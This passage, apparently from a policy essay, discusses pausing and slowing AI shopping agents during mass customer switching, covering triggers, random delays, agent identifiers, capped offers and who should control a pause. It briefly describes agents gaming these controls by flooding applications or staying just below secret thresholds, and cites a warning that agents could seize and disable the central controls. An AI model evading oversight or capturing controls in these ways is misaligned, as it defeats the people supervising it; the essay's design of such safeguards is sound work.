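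A better trigger is the number of customers who switch. If 1% of the million customers normally switch each month, that is about 333 a day. Suppose switching pauses once 3,333 customers, ten times the normal daily number, have applied within 24 hours. In the example, 31,250 customers apply every hour, so the pause would begin after about six minutes. But the same trigger would stop customers from leaving a supplier that had cheated them. Someone would also have to count the applications. Electricity markets often have a central register of which supplier serves which home, but most other markets have nothing similar.

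**The delay.** If every switch takes effect exactly 24 hours after the application, the whole wave arrives a day later. Supplier A at least has time to notice and withdraw its offer. Giving each customer a random wait of up to 30 days works better, because it spreads the wave out:

750,000 customers / 30 days = 25,000 a day

If each agent checks the price again before its switch takes effect, customers who haven't yet switched can stay with their current supplier once supplier A raises its price. The average wait of 15 days costs a customer about 50 cents of a $12 annual saving. The same delay would be useless for someone booking tomorrow's flight. Agents could also get around the delay by applying to all the suppliers at once and later cancelling all but one application, which would make demand look much larger than it is. Spreading decisions out has limits when there are very many agents,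 as Wang and Saxena showed with simulated traders.

An identifier that ties each application to a verified customer prevents double counting. It also prevents sabotage, since a rival could otherwise stop all switching with 3,333 fake applications. To learn why so many real customers are moving, the supervisor would also need to know which model and version each agent runs on. If most of the applications came from a newly updated model, its developer could reverse the update. But owners can mislabel their agents, and no company issues identifiers for agents that people run on their own computers.

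Using a variety of AI models would help if a faulty update caused the switching, but it would do little if the cause were a real price cut, because any competent shopping agent would respond to one. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) presents a model in which separating agents into groups and making them more varied limits how far a failure spreads, but only preventing or removing the shared cause reduces the risk that remains.

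A simpler remedy is for sellers to cap their offers, as traders do in an order book, where every offer is for a stated number of shares. A price on a website usually has no stated limit. If supplier A limited its new price to the first 100,000 applicants, it would never have to serve 750,000. It could instead choose the 100,000 by lottery, to avoid a race between agents. This would not require a regulator, but it works only for sellers who foresee the problem.

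### Objections and replies

Pauses can do more harm outside finance. An investor who can't trade for 15 minutes still owns the same shares, but a patient whose agent can't order medicine may be in danger. This is why Tomašev and colleagues would pause only non-essential activity. Someone then has to decide which work is essential, and owners have a reason to claim that their agents' work qualifies. Slowing agents down is safer than stopping them, and people could still place urgent orders themselves.

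Agents may also learn to anticipate the triggers. They might rush to act before a pause, as in the magnet effect, or stay just below the threshold. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to stay just below it and want to keep the exact triggers secret. Reid and colleagues want the same secrecy for limits on the use of shared resources. Secrecy makes it harder to stay just below a limit, but it may not prevent a rush, because agents that can't tell when a pause will come have reason to act even earlier. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check that the supervisor treats everyone alike.

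Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, by contrast, publish all the rules and penalties. Publishing matters for fines, which deter only agents that know about them, but a pause also stops agents that have never heard of it. A supervisor could therefore publish the penalties and who may order a pause, but keep the exact threshold for a pause secret and disclose it after each use.

Strict rules may also drive activity to places without them, just as a cryptocurrency keeps trading on other exchanges when one halts. Tomašev and colleagues call for international agreements on basic safety standards. Until those exist, the most practical approach is to apply the rules through services that agents can't easily do without, such as payment networks and large marketplaces, though this would do little to control code and other work that needs no payment.

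Finally, the power to pause the agents is worth capturing. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take over the central controls and disable or misuse them. Kurshan and colleagues would divide supervision among several independent bodies, which would make capture harder but would also make it harder to stop all the agents at once.

Sellers have an interest in such controls. *Consumer Agents* (Van Loo, 2026) describes how businesses, including Amazon, already use lawsuits and technical barriers against customers' shopping agents. In the electricity example, the three suppliers losing customers would gain from every extra day of a pause, so suppliers shouldn't decide when it begins or ends.
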